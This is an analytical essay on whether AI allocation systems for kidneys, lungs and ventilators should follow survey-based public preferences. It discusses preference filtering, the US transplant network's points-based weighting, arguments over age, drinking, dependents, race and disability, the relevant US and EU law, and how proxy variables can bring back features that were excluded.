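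A worse difficulty is deciding which judgments are biased. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count a judgment as biased if it results from a cognitive bias or from a feature that should not affect it. A designer can't tell whether a preference for younger patients is biased in the second sense without already knowing whether age should count, which is the question at issue. They rely on public agreement to identify the features that should not count. This is enough for race, but public agreement about age would mostly keep the preference for younger patients from being classed as a bias.

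Researchers also disagree about whether to correct what people say or what they choose. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) suggest using behaviour to correct what people say. They cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. Women who would continue the pregnancy have less reason to take the test, so they are less likely to be in the second group, which weakens the comparison. More importantly, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use stated judgments to remove biases from choices, so one team's correction could undo the other's.

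If a program predicts what a surgeon would decide when rested and informed, the surgeon can at least partly check the prediction by looking at the case again the next day. But nobody can consult an ideally informed public. A designer could show the corrected rule to a new group of people and ask whether they accept it. Their acceptance would make it easier to believe that the correction served their own values, but a refusal would be harder to interpret, because they might be rejecting someone else's values or might have the bias that the designer tried to remove.

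### Preferences that should not count at all

Other writers would exclude some preferences even if they are informed and sincere. The economist John Harsanyi defended a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy people's preferences, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977) he excluded those that spring from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that our moral duties to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt someone else out of spite.

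Harsanyi's argument excludes preferences because of their motives, but a kidney survey records only choices. One respondent may pass over a heavy drinker out of contempt, and another because it seems unfair that someone who took care of their health should go without. The argument excludes only the first preference, but both respondents give the same answer. It also doesn't exclude a preference for the young that comes from sympathy for people who have had fewer years of life.

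In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what people want for themselves, from external preferences, about what others should get. He imagined healthy citizens who want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than to a black patient who needs it more. If officials count these preferences, the white patient benefits from other people's approval as well as from his own need, and the medicine no longer goes where it would help the patients most. Dworkin thought that external preferences were often too entangled with personal ones for officials to remove them, which was one of his reasons for giving individuals rights that a majority cannot override.

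Nearly every preference in the kidney surveys is external by Dworkin's definition, because respondents were choosing for strangers. Excluding all external preferences would discard their sympathy for the sickest patient along with any prejudice. But Dworkin was attacking the idea that officials should add up people's wishes and satisfy as many as possible. Researchers can avoid his objection by treating the answers as judgments about what is fair. This makes it harder to argue that the system should follow the choices. A person whose wish loses can complain that it wasn't counted, but a judgment can be wrong however many people share it, so the designer has to consider the reasons for it as well as the number of votes.

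In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin compared two ways to filter preferences. Officials can refuse to count certain preferences, or they can count them all and forbid certain results, as a bill of rights does. A survey about who should get a kidney filters the input if it never mentions race, while a designer can filter the output by fitting a weight for criminal record and then setting it to zero. Goodin also argued that people filter some of their own preferences when they have to defend their views in public, since "I don't like drinkers" is unlikely to persuade anyone. That favours group deliberation over private online surveys, though people may only be learning which reasons sound respectable.

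### Checking public preferences against several theories

Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell have tried to turn these ideas into a procedure. In *From public preferences to ethical policy* (2019), they proposed that public preferences should guide the design of self-driving cars only after being screened for bias, and only as far as they match major ethical theories. Their longer 2021 paper explains how this would work.

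They reject the philosopher John Harris's view that the public preferences collected by the Moral Machine are worthless. They argue that there is no agreed moral theory to use instead, and that theories themselves rest partly on the intuitions of a small number of philosophers, which are also sensitive to wording. Ignoring the public would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". But they also oppose deciding by referendum, since majorities have supported slavery and the subordination of women.

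Researchers would first check that the preferences are stable, informed and representative. Then a group that includes policymakers, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public would compare them with several moral theories. The group would reject any preference that most reasonable theories oppose, however popular it is, and give strong weight in policy to those that many theories support. The table shows how this works for three preferences from the Moral Machine and one about disability from other research.

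| Public preference | Utilitarian view | Contractualist view | Kantian view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save women over men | Reject | Reject | Reject | Drop it |
| Save more people | Accept | Accept | Treat each person equally, perhaps by tossing a coin | Keep it |
| Save the young | Accept, as they have more life ahead | Probably accept if the gap is large | Reject | Perhaps count large differences only |
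| Save people without disabilities | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps for very severe disabilities | Reject | Needs more research |

A contractualist approach is to ask what rule people would choose if they didn't know which of those affected they would be. In one study that put people in roughly this position, participants gave priority to whoever would live much longer, but tended to toss a coin when the choice was between 40 and 41 years of life.

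The procedure works best for features such as sex, where it is least needed because few people would defend using them. Savulescu and colleagues say they have no ready recipe for a popular preference that some theories support and others reject, such as the preference for saving the young. Counting theories won't settle the matter, because the two-to-one majority for the young would become a tie if the table had a separate column for the view that everyone should have an equal chance of rescue.

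The screening stage also involves moral decisions. Savulescu and colleagues say that people who regard disability as a mere difference would see the preference for non-disabled patients as prejudice, and might remove it before consulting any theory. People who regard disability as a disadvantage would keep the preference. The screeners would therefore answer much of the moral question when they decide which preferences to remove.

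Savulescu and colleagues may also have accepted the Moral Machine data too readily. They infer that people's answers are robust partly because written and pictorial versions gave the same results. But comparing those versions could not reveal the effect Bigman and Gray found when they added equal treatment as a third answer.

### Is filtering paternalistic?

All these proposals let experts decide which of the public's views are good enough to count, so an obvious objection is that they are paternalistic. Strictly speaking, though, paternalism means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good, and Harsanyi and Dworkin filter preferences to protect other people. A designer who ignores a respondent's dislike of drinkers is protecting drinkers, who have a good claim to protection, rather than trying to make the respondent better off.

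The charge fits Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's corrections better, since correcting people's judgments means telling them what they would think if they thought properly. Their defence is that the corrected judgment expresses people's own values. This is persuasive when people can see the correction and reject it, as the surgeon can at 3 a.m., but much less so when a hospital adopts a whole population's corrected judgments and nobody in that population has seen them.

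Filtering can also be criticised as unequal, even if it isn't paternalistic. If a designer discards the view of someone who would favour parents but keeps that of someone who would favour the most urgent patient, the first person has less influence over a policy that governs them both. A supporter of filtering can answer that nobody is entitled to influence how strangers rank in a queue for kidneys. But the same is true of the experts who do the filtering, so their authority has to come from elsewhere, such as a law or an accountable public body.

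### What happened when the US transplant network asked

The US transplant network has such authority, and it has used comparisons to help set its rules. In December 2018, its board approved a plan called *continuous distribution* for every organ. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* explains that the plan replaces classes of patients, separated by hard boundaries, with a single points total. Each attribute, such as medical urgency, has a rating scale that says how highly a patient rates on it, and a weight that says how much the attribute matters:

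total score = sum over all attributes of (weight × rating)

Participants in the 2022 kidney exercise compared eight attributes in 28 pairs. One pair was a medically urgent patient who could no longer have dialysis and a patient who lived very near the donor hospital. For each pair, participants rated how much more important one was than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9. The method used, the analytic hierarchy process, calculates weights whose ratios match the answers. Suppose someone rates urgency 3 times as important as waiting time and 6 times as important as nearness, and waiting time twice as important as nearness. The weights are then 67%, 22% and 11%. If the answers contradict one another, the weights are a compromise between them.

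Participants ranked medical urgency first and nearness last. They were split on whether to rank patients under 18 above people who had once donated an organ. The results also depended on whose answers counted most. Larkin gives one set of weights in which every participant counts equally, so hospital staff dominate, and another in which each of six groups counts equally. The second set gives a sixth of the influence to the group made up of the general public and "other", which had only about four people.

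The committee kept many decisions for itself. It had chosen the attributes, with federal law in mind, and used clinical data instead of opinions where it could compare attributes on a common scale. It was also responsible for the rating scales, which can matter as much as the weights. In the example above, waiting time is worth up to 22 points. A 10-year wait earns all 22 if full marks require 10 years, but only 11 if they require 20 years and the scale rises evenly, which is no more than a patient gets for living next door to the hospital.

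The fixed list kept contentious features out of the scores, but people still raised them in their reasons. One participant wanted to know whether a patient's own behaviour had contributed to the medical emergency. Another favoured children because they had a better chance of making "positive changes to our world", which comes close to judging patients by their social worth. A living donor appealed to principle, saying that the network had promised donors priority and that lowering it would be bad faith. Some participants had a personal stake, including a patient who argued for prioritising people who are hard to match and mentioned being one of them. The published weights combine all these answers without separating those based on principle from those based on prejudice or personal interest.

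The kidney plan has not yet become policy, as far as published updates show. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency told the network to pause related work on continuous distribution after reviewing cases in which organs went to patients out of the official order. In January 2026, officials were still considering draft remedies, including a faster procedure for hard-to-place kidneys.

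Lung allocation shows what can happen once such a system is running. Alcorn's *Prioritizing Organ Transplant Allocation using AHP* described early modelling in which the new policies would cut waiting-list deaths by over a third and make organ placement more efficient. But HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* reports that out-of-order allocation rose around when the lung system began, though the policy may not have caused the rise. In November 2025, the network's board voted to change the weights. According to Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*, the board took points from patients whose blood type or height makes them hard to match and gave those points to travel efficiency. The foundation, which campaigned against the change, says that the network's lung committee unanimously opposed it and that the board voted without the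 usual prior public comment.

The new weights were in force by May 2026, and HRSA (2026) invited comments on the broader policy until July 3. The comparisons had informed the original system, but the board could change its weights in a single vote, and it did so for practical reasons, without appealing to public choices or to a moral principle. Because the weights were published, however, patients' groups could see which patients would lose points. They would have learned much less from a principle such as "allocate lungs efficiently". In a letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) asked when the change would happen and how candidates would hear about it.

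### When each side's argument is strongest

Choices have the strongest claim to the last word when people already agree which features should count and disagree only about how much weight to give each. Few people object in principle to considering urgency or waiting time, and no principle determines how many years of waiting equal a given risk of death. The claim is stronger if respondents could choose equal treatment, gave much the same answers on another day and included people who might lose under the resulting policy. It is stronger still if respondents have seen what their choices imply for all patients and would stand by those choices.

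The case for putting principles above choices is strongest when a majority would impose a loss on people who are few in number or missing from the survey. Principles should also prevail when people disown their choices after seeing the pattern, because the principle is then what those people want. A principle that an accountable body has published, with reasons and a way to object, has more authority than one stated in a survey response. It must also be clear enough to apply. "Treat patients fairly" cannot be used to reject a weight, because supporters of almost any weight can say that it is fair.

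Age is a hard case because there are reasons both to follow public judgment and to override it. Some people still favour the young after careful deliberation, and their reasons are neither spiteful nor confused. But older patients are easy to outvote, and professional guidance gives reasons for protecting them. More survey responses would show how many people hold each view, but not whether that number should decide the matter. A legislature or a transplant board can make that decision and answer for it in elections, in court or in public hearings. A software team that quietly sets the weight of age, whether to −2.42 or to zero, makes the same decision without having to answer to the patients.

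## Which features should be excluded, and on what grounds

A designer who bars a feature that most people would use needs a reason that doesn't depend on how many people agree. A feature is *suspect* if there is a moral or legal reason to bar it, whatever people choose.

In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which patients with kidney failure would receive regular dialysis, and it excluded few personal features from consideration. The treatment could keep patients alive, but the new centre that offered it had only a few machines. Doctors turned away patients they considered medically unsuitable, and seven volunteers, most of them not doctors, chose among the rest. They took into account age, sex, marital status, dependents, income, education, occupation and "future potential". *Life* magazine described their meetings in 1962, and critics later objected that they favoured people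 who lived as they did, such as churchgoers with steady jobs. In 1972, Congress largely removed the need to choose by extending Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to nearly everyone with kidney failure.

An AI system could easily repeat the committee's work. If a survey included dependents, contribution to society and criminal record, a model fitted to the answers would rank patients by much the same features as the committee used, but with fixed weights instead of a discussion. To prevent this, a designer has to know what was wrong with using those features.

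### Four reasons to bar a feature

A feature might be excluded because it has no bearing on who needs a treatment or would benefit from it, because the person has no control over it, because using it may continue a history of discrimination, or because using it may rank people by their worth, as the Seattle committee did. The table applies these reasons to six contested features and to blood type, which transplant doctors have to consider.

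| Feature | No bearing on need or benefit? | Beyond the person's control? | Continues past discrimination? | Ranks people by worth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood type | No | Yes | No | No |
| Race | Yes, once doctors know the patient's health | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Disability | Depends on the disability | Usually | Yes | Often |
| Age | No | Yes | Partly | Depends on the reason |
| Past heavy drinking | No | Partly | Partly | Depends on the reason |
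| Criminal record | Usually | Partly | Often | Usually |
| Dependents | Yes, for the patient | Partly | No | Depends on the reason |

Excluding features because people can't control them would rule out far too much. The philosopher McMahan (2007), in *Justice and Liability in Organ Allocation*, lists age, ability to benefit and social worth as things people can't control. A hospital that excluded features on this ground would therefore have to ignore whether a transplant would work. It could still consider a patient's criminal record, since most people can avoid committing crimes.

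Medical irrelevance is a better test, but it can let in features that should be excluded, because even an accurate group average can be a bad reason to turn away an individual patient. Grimley Evans (1997), in *Rationing health care by age*, points out that black patients and patients from lower social classes may do worse on average. Few people would conclude that doctors should treat them last.

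Neither race nor the colour of a patient's shirt should affect who gets a kidney. A history of discrimination explains why using race is worse, but it can't be the only reason to exclude a feature, because there is no such history for shirt colour.

Ranking people by worth comes closest to explaining what was wrong in Seattle, but whether a feature ranks people this way depends on why someone uses it. One committee member might vote for a mother of three because she seems a respectable citizen, and another might vote for her because her children would lose her. A designer therefore has to ask why a feature should count in the decision, as well as which feature it is.

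### Age: a fair innings or plain ageism?

The economist Alan Williams gave the best-known defence of counting age, the "fair innings" argument, named after a turn at batting in cricket. In *Intergenerational Equity*, Williams (1997) describes the feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, such as seventy years. On this view, people who die sooner have been cheated, and people who live longer are "living on borrowed time". The argument concerns a person's whole life, not their present condition, and its aim is to reduce inequality between lives.

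Suppose a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old would each gain ten healthy years from a kidney. Someone who only wants to maximise health has no reason to prefer either, but Williams would favour the 30-year-old, who has had forty fewer years. He concluded that giving people a fair innings requires more discrimination against older people than efficiency alone does. According to *One and done?*, an article on repeated access to scarce treatments, he called for "self-restraint by us elderly", especially those who had enjoyed good health.

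John Harris, the critic of the Moral Machine, had proposed an earlier version of the fair innings argument that treats everyone equally until about 70 and gives them lower priority afterwards (Savulescu, 2025, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*). If a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old would each gain 20 years, Harris would give them equal claims, while Williams's concern for equal lifetimes favours the younger one. Because the two versions can disagree, "the fair innings argument" is not precise enough to put into software.

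Grimley Evans, a professor of medicine for older people, thought that denying people care because of their age was unethical in Britain. He reported that the National Health Service already gave older patients worse treatment for heart attacks and cancer. He objected mainly that doctors treated each patient as an average member of an age group, even though many older people are as fit as much younger ones. This is a strong objection to guessing a patient's health from a birth date, but it doesn't refute the fair innings argument, which is about how many years someone has already had, and a birth date is enough to calculate that exactly.

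Grimley Evans also replied that if what matters is how much good a life has contained, its length is a crude measure. A fairer calculation would give rich and fortunate people lower priority than poor people of the same age, and probably women lower priority than men, because women live longer. He did not say whether he meant this as a serious proposal or as a way to show that the idea was absurd. Williams accepted part of the point. He called age at death only a "first approximation" and wanted to count quality of life too.

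Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, illustrates the problem with quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less. One person averages 0.95 a year and another, who has been ill since birth, averages 0.6. By the age of 57, the healthier person has had 57 × 0.95 = 54.15, which is more than the 90 × 0.6 = 54 the other has had by the age of 90. A rule that puts the 90-year-old last would favour the person who has already had more. Davies adds that poverty, racism or other injustice is often why an older person's life has gone badly, so such a rule can further disadvantage people who have already been treated unjustly.

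The strongest reply is that the most disadvantaged people often don't reach old age. Davies cites Govind Persad and Steven Joffe, who note that 78% of Americans under 21 who died of COVID-19 belonged to minorities. Davies accepts that early death is a grave injustice but says that a long, hard life can be one too. He suggests that low priority for the old is unfair, but that priority for the very young might be fair, because a child who dies at two has had less of life than almost anyone, however fortunate the family.

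Surveys that compare patients of 30 and 70 can't show whether people who choose the 30-year-old want to favor young adults or put the old last. These people may have no preference between a 50-year-old and a 70-year-old. Davies recommends testing an age limit by comparing patients just above and just below it.

Defenders of age limits also deny that ageism is like racism. Everyone who lives long enough is young first and old later, so a lasting rule that favours the young can treat people equally over their whole lives. No rule about race gives everyone a turn at being favoured. *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels’ Just health* discusses the philosopher's related idea that it can be prudent to take age into account when a limited health budget has to cover every stage of life. But the argument about whole lives works poorly for people who are already old when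 the rule begins. Today's 70-year-olds would get lower priority now without having had higher priority at 30.

Ageism is a sound objection to treating a fit 70-year-old as frail and to the view that old people matter less, but not to the view that someone who has lived only a short time should get priority.

### Drinking and personal responsibility

In *Should Alcoholics Compete Equally for Liver Transplantation?*, the American doctors Moss and Siegler (1991) argued that people whose alcoholism had destroyed their livers should get lower priority for transplants. US surgeons had performed fewer than 2,000 liver transplants in 1989, and equal treatment could have added more than 30,000 candidates a year, though nobody knew how many would be medically eligible. Patients with kidney failure can have dialysis, but everyone who missed out on a liver would die.

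Moss and Siegler accepted that alcoholism is a disease and blamed patients only for failing to get treatment. Liver failure usually followed 10 to 20 years of heavy drinking, and one review had found that more than two thirds of people who accepted treatment improved. The doctors compared alcoholism to a form of diabetes that patients have to manage with insulin for life. They also feared that the public would stop supporting transplants if alcoholics received more than half of the livers.

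This position resembles *luck egalitarianism*, the view that inequalities are unfair when they come from bad luck rather than people's own choices. On that view, a child born with a liver disease has a stronger claim than someone who refused treatment for drinking.

McMahan reaches a similar conclusion from the ethics of self-defence. If someone attacks you without justification, you may kill the attacker to save yourself, because the attacker is responsible for the fact that one of you must die. McMahan then imagines a reckless driver who is already waiting for a liver transplant when he hits a pedestrian and destroys the pedestrian's liver. If one liver becomes available, the pedestrian should get it. In another case, a reckless driver damages only his own liver and competes for a transplant with a woman who caught hepatitis C from a childhood transfusion. McMahan thinks the woman should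 have priority because the driver's recklessness made him her rival, and that the same reasoning applies to alcoholics.

The argument depends mostly on the last case, which is weaker than the others. The driver did not damage the woman's liver. McMahan admits that the driver's responsibility is modest, and would let both patients have part of the liver if surgeons could divide it. When they can't, a small difference in responsibility determines who lives.

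Addiction makes the difference even smaller. McMahan quotes an official at the US alcohol research institute who said that drinking is beyond an addicted person's control. He replies that many alcoholics do stop, and that reduced responsibility is still responsibility. His reply is fair but incomplete, because a liver can't be partly withheld to match reduced responsibility, the way a fine can be lowered. As Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out, losing a life-saving transplant may be far too harsh a result for drinking, even for someone who could have stopped.

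Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues warn that policies based on responsibility may also harm disadvantaged groups, because things outside people's control influence how much they drink. Genes also affect who develops liver disease. Moss and Siegler conceded that poor alcoholics had a stronger claim to a liver than rich ones, because many treatment programmes were closed to people without money or insurance. They would also accept patients who had stopped drinking and had never been offered treatment.

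Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey described patients by how many drinks they had before diagnosis, which doesn't show whether anyone offered them treatment. So even if Moss and Siegler's policy is right, an AI system couldn't carry it out using the survey's weight for heavy drinking, because it couldn't tell which patients are exceptions.

Judging patients by responsibility can also turn back into judging their worth. Someone who ruined their liver rescuing a child from a fire also knowingly took a risk, but few people would put the rescuer last. To exempt rescuers and not drinkers, a hospital has to decide which risks are worth taking. McMahan himself doubts that any health service could use responsibility as a general criterion. It would have to trace the causes of each illness, and if it singled out alcoholics, they could fairly ask why obese patients kept their place in the queue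 for hearts.

Drinking can still help predict how a transplant will turn out. In the series of patients that Moss and Siegler discuss, 11.5% of alcoholics returned to drinking, compared with 43% of those who had been sober for less than six months. One-year survival in that group was 64%, against 74% overall. These are old results from selected patients, but they provide a reason other than blame to consider recent drinking.

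### Dependents and the claims of childless people

The argument for counting dependents is that they benefit too. If a transplant saves a mother of three, three children keep a parent, and they can't protect themselves from the loss. A designer can care about this without thinking that mothers are better people. This also differs from most of what the Seattle committee considered, since a child's need for a parent doesn't depend on the parent's income or respectability.

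A childless patient can answer that the kidney is for the person who needs it. Harris's account of the value of life supports this answer. As Savulescu describes it, a life matters because the person living it values it, so people who equally want to go on living have equal claims. A childless person has as much to lose by dying as a parent does. Some people also never had the chance to have children, and a rule that favours parents would put them at a medical disadvantage as well.

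It is also hard to justify counting a patient's children but not the other people who benefit from the patient. A patient may care for an elderly father, employ fifty people or be the only doctor in a small town. If benefits to others count, all of these should count to some extent, and the hospital would soon be estimating each patient's usefulness. If only children count, the hospital needs to explain why a disabled adult sibling who depends on the patient doesn't. The explanation might be that young children are unusually vulnerable and easy to identify, but that would support a narrow rule about young children better than a weight that grows with every dependent.

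Neither argument is decisive, but the one for equal claims seems stronger for ordinary allocation. A government can help bereaved children in other ways, but it can't compensate a patient who dies after being passed over for having no children. The case for giving parents priority is stronger when there is no medical reason to choose between two patients, although both could instead be given an equal chance.

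### Race, disability and criminal record

Race is the easiest case for exclusion because nearly all the reasons support it. People can't choose their race, hospitals have a history of racial discrimination, and doctors who have a patient's test results rarely have to know the patient's race to judge need or benefit. Most people also reject the use of race, as the British ventilator surveys showed.

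Disability needs more care, since some conditions greatly reduce the benefit of a treatment and others don't affect it. Savulescu cites a study of major US children's heart transplant centres that found only 26 patients with Down syndrome on their lists between 1992 and 2020. The outcomes of those selected were comparable with other children's. Doctors may have chosen unusually healthy candidates, but the result counts against refusing every child with the condition. Savulescu thinks nobody would reasonably give a permanently unconscious patient equal priority for an organ. But he sees a strong case for giving equal consideration to blind, deaf or paralysed people, who report being about as happy as others once they have adapted.

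A criminal record usually doesn't predict whether a transplant will work. It can't support McMahan's argument from responsibility either, because the crime didn't cause the need for an organ. He imagines a murderer who caught hepatitis C as a child and a pleasant man who ruined his own liver by driving recklessly. The argument favours the murderer. McMahan admits that, all things considered, his own intuition favours the other man, which suggests how readily a judgment of a person's general worth enters the decision.

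### Barred, used as evidence or used to break ties

Excluding a feature such as age can mean several policies. The strictest bars any use of the feature, as German law does when a self-driving car has to weigh one life against another. This policy suits race and criminal record. Deleting the feature from the data may not be enough to enforce it, because other data can carry the same information.

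A less strict policy uses a feature only as evidence of medical benefit. Age may then help predict survival, but it should not decide between two patients with the same predicted benefit. The survival score used to allocate kidneys in the US uses age this way. This policy also suits recent drinking and disabilities that affect survival, provided doctors check the predictions against actual outcomes.

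Such evidence can still be contentious, as it was in British hospitals during the pandemic. Their guidance used a frailty scale, which Savulescu describes as a stand-in for a patient's chance of survival and expected length and quality of life. After complaints that the scale would disadvantage disabled people, its use was restricted to older patients. *Frailty Triage* describes this as replacing one form of discrimination with another, but also reports a possible medical justification. In a Canadian study of intensive care, 36% of frail patients under 65 died within a year, compared with 59% of those aged 65 or over.

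A hospital can also keep a feature out of the main ranking and use it only to break ties. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of COVID-19 guidelines, reports that the Australian and New Zealand intensive care society would put patients who had "lived through fewer life stages" first among those with similar clinical priority. Canadian and Pakistani guidelines contained similar suggestions. A Belgian ethics committee and the Spanish health ministry rejected the idea, which the ministry considered a violation of equal human dignity.

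Tie-breaking made a large difference in Freedman and colleagues' simulations, and its effect grows with the number of ties. If "similar" priority means chances of survival within ten percentage points of each other, age could decide many cases. A designer who allows age as a tie-breaker should therefore define a tie narrowly and publish how often age breaks one.

### What the law requires in late 2026

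In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers health programmes that receive federal money. HHS (2026), the federal health department, summarises it as a ban on discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI systems and paper checklists. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these features as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but they don't have to remove the inputs. The duty doesn't apply to the companies that build the tools.

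A federal court has since struck down parts of the regulation. According to IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026), a notice for employee benefits managers, those parts extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS said in June 2026 that the core protections remained in effect.

Federal rules come close to allowing age only as evidence of something else. Under the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, a programme may use age to approximate another characteristic if it has to measure that characteristic, age is a reasonable guide to it, and measuring it directly in each person is impractical. A hospital with good individual estimates of survival would find it harder to defend using age alone. The rules also contain other exceptions, so they do not completely ban fair innings policies.

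The disability rules are more specific. A 2024 regulation under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act forbids providers with federal health funding to deny treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, or because they think a disabled person's life is worth less. They also may not limit access to treatment with a measure that values extra years of life less because the patient is disabled. In December 2025, HHS (2025) proposed revising a different clause, on gender dysphoria. The National Women's Law Center, which opposed the change, reported the final version in November in *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration’s Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026). The revision leaves the medical treatment provisions in place.

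Protection against indirect racial discrimination has weakened. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that ends the US Department of Health and Human Services' use of disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one racial group more than others, even if it never mentions race. Deliberate racial discrimination remains illegal.

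None of these laws lists dependents, criminal record or drinking as a protected feature, although alcoholism can sometimes count as a disability. A US hospital could therefore comply with a ban on using race and still have to decide for itself whether parents go first.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists emergency healthcare triage systems as high-risk, which should include an AI system that ranks patients for ventilators in an emergency. Kidney allocation is less clearly covered, though the list also includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for healthcare. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, look for biases in their data that could lead to illegal discrimination, and make human oversight possible. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed systems and to August 2028 for AI in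 regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act doesn't specify which features a triage system may use. It relies on other laws to define illegal discrimination. An EU directive bans racial discrimination in healthcare, but the main directive on age covers employment, not healthcare. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits age discrimination, but too generally for a designer to know whether a fair innings tie-breaker is legal.

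### Who may overrule the public?

Williams thought that public bodies should ask people which tradeoffs they would make and follow the median answer. *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse* (Williams 2001) describes two groups of equal size with life expectancies of 78 and 73 years. People choose between two extra years for everyone and four extra years for the worse-off group alone. The researcher then cuts the four years to three, and later to two. Someone who still favours the worse-off group at two years would deny the other group two extra years only to narrow the gap, since the worse-off group gains two years either way. Repeating the exercise with men and women, or with old and young, would show which inequalities people care about most.

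He was suspicious of experts who disqualify the public's answers. A vote for the death penalty might not count if it rested on a false belief about deterrence, but officials couldn't discard a sincere vote for retribution just because they disliked the principle. By the same reasoning, a designer who sets the weight of age to zero may be discarding the fair innings view because it is unpopular among ethicists.

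Grimley Evans had already complained that surveys about age seldom let respondents choose between patients by coin toss, and never include a control question in which the patients differ in skin colour. If they did include one, and respondents favoured white patients, no researcher would recommend following that preference. Almost everyone therefore accepts that some features should be excluded even if a majority wants to use them, and the dispute is about which ones. Grimley Evans rejected the charge of paternalism and said that a society's values should prevail over the prejudices of some of its members.

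His weak point is that he inferred those values from British history and the rhetoric of the main parties, which leaves a great deal to one professor's judgment. Williams could have inferred something else from the same material. A law is a better source, because a legislature has debated it, courts interpret it and a later majority can change it openly.

Rights are supposed to bind majorities, because the people who need them often can't win a vote. Patients with rare disabilities will be a small share of any survey, however well researchers run it. When a designer excludes disability as a measure of a life's value because the law requires it, the designer is applying a limit that the majority has accepted through its institutions, even if most respondents would ignore it when choosing between two patients. The designer is not replacing the public's opinion with an expert's.

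That defence doesn't cover every feature that experts dislike. Moss and Siegler said that a majority's view of alcoholics might be wrong but still deserved serious consideration, and this seems right where no law addresses the feature. Most people in the survey by Wilkinson and colleagues chose a parent over a patient without dependents. A hospital may have good reasons to make its software ignore dependents, but it should publish them and have a public body approve the rule, because no existing right settles the matter.

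## How an excluded feature returns through other data

A hospital that deletes patients' birth dates but keeps their survival estimates may still favour the young, as the US kidney score illustrates. If the hospital's software learns from people's choices, it can also transfer any weight that people gave to age itself to the remaining data.

### What a deleted column leaves behind

In a simplified example, each extra year of age means 0.4 fewer life-years gained from a transplant, so a 70-year-old gains 16 fewer than a 30-year-old. The model weighs only life-years, at 0.1 log-odds each. *Log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds that people choose one patient over the other, and zero means an even split. The younger patient leads by 16 × 0.1 = 1.6, which gives

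P(younger patient) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.6)) = about 83%

A model trained on the choices of people who cared only about life-years would produce the same result, even though none of them held age itself against the older patient.

Now suppose that those people also penalised age itself, at 0.04 log-odds per year. Over 40 years this adds another 1.6 to the younger patient's advantage, for a total of 3.2, so the younger patient is chosen about 96% of the time. A model without age as an input can still match these choices. Each additional year of age comes with 0.4 fewer life-years, so it lowers a patient's log-odds by 0.04 for age and 0.04 for life-years, or 0.08 in total. If life-years have to account for the full 0.08, their weight becomes 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.2, twice what people gave them.

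Someone who inspected the model would find no weight for age, only a large weight for life-years. The doubled weight also hurts patients who aren't old. Suppose two patients are both 30, but one would gain 16 fewer years because of an illness. The people who trained the model would choose the healthier patient 83% of the time, but the model predicts 96%. It treats the sick patient as if he or she were also 40 years older.

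In real data, life-years depend on health as well as age, so less of the penalty carries over. If age explained half of the variation in life-years, the weight on life-years would rise to roughly 0.15. But medical files contain other clues to age, such as diabetes, years on dialysis or a note that the patient has retired. Each may be a weak proxy, but a model that combines them can still estimate age quite well.

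### Four remedies

The table shows what four remedies would do if people's choices had penalised age directly.

| Remedy | Younger patient wins | What it preserves | What it costs | When the designer needs to know patients' ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop age | 96% | All the other data | Life-years carry the penalty for age | Only to check the results |
| Drop age and its proxies | 50% | Equal chances for old and young | The software can't tell who would benefit most | To find the proxies |
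| Train with age, then neutralise it | 83% | The weight people gave to life-years | Older patients still usually lose | During training |
| Constrain outcomes, here to equal chances | 50% | A chosen balance between age groups | Some kidneys go to patients who gain less from them | To set the balance and check it |

In this example, dropping the proxies leaves the software with no information to base a decision on, so it has to choose at random. It would also choose at random between two 30-year-olds, even if one would gain two years of life and the other twenty. In a real hospital, most medical facts have some connection with age, so the designer would have to decide how strong the connection must be before a fact is excluded.

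Including age in the training data gives each feature its own weight, 0.1 for life-years and −0.04 for age. When the software later compares two patients, it treats them as the same age, so only the difference in life-years counts. This remedy suits a designer who accepts age as evidence of benefit but not as a reason in itself to favor one patient over another.

It would fail on the data in the example, however, because life-years there fall by exactly 0.4 with every year of age. Weights of 0.2 on life-years and zero on age therefore fit people's choices just as well as weights of 0.1 and −0.04, and the data can't be used to determine which pair is right. That requires examples of patients who are the same age but have different prospects, or who have the same prospects at different ages. A survey that varies age and life expectancy separately therefore helps the designer build the system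 and understand what people meant. Even then, the estimates of life-years may be unfair. If hospitals gave older patients worse care in the past, the records will make their prospects look worse than they need to be.

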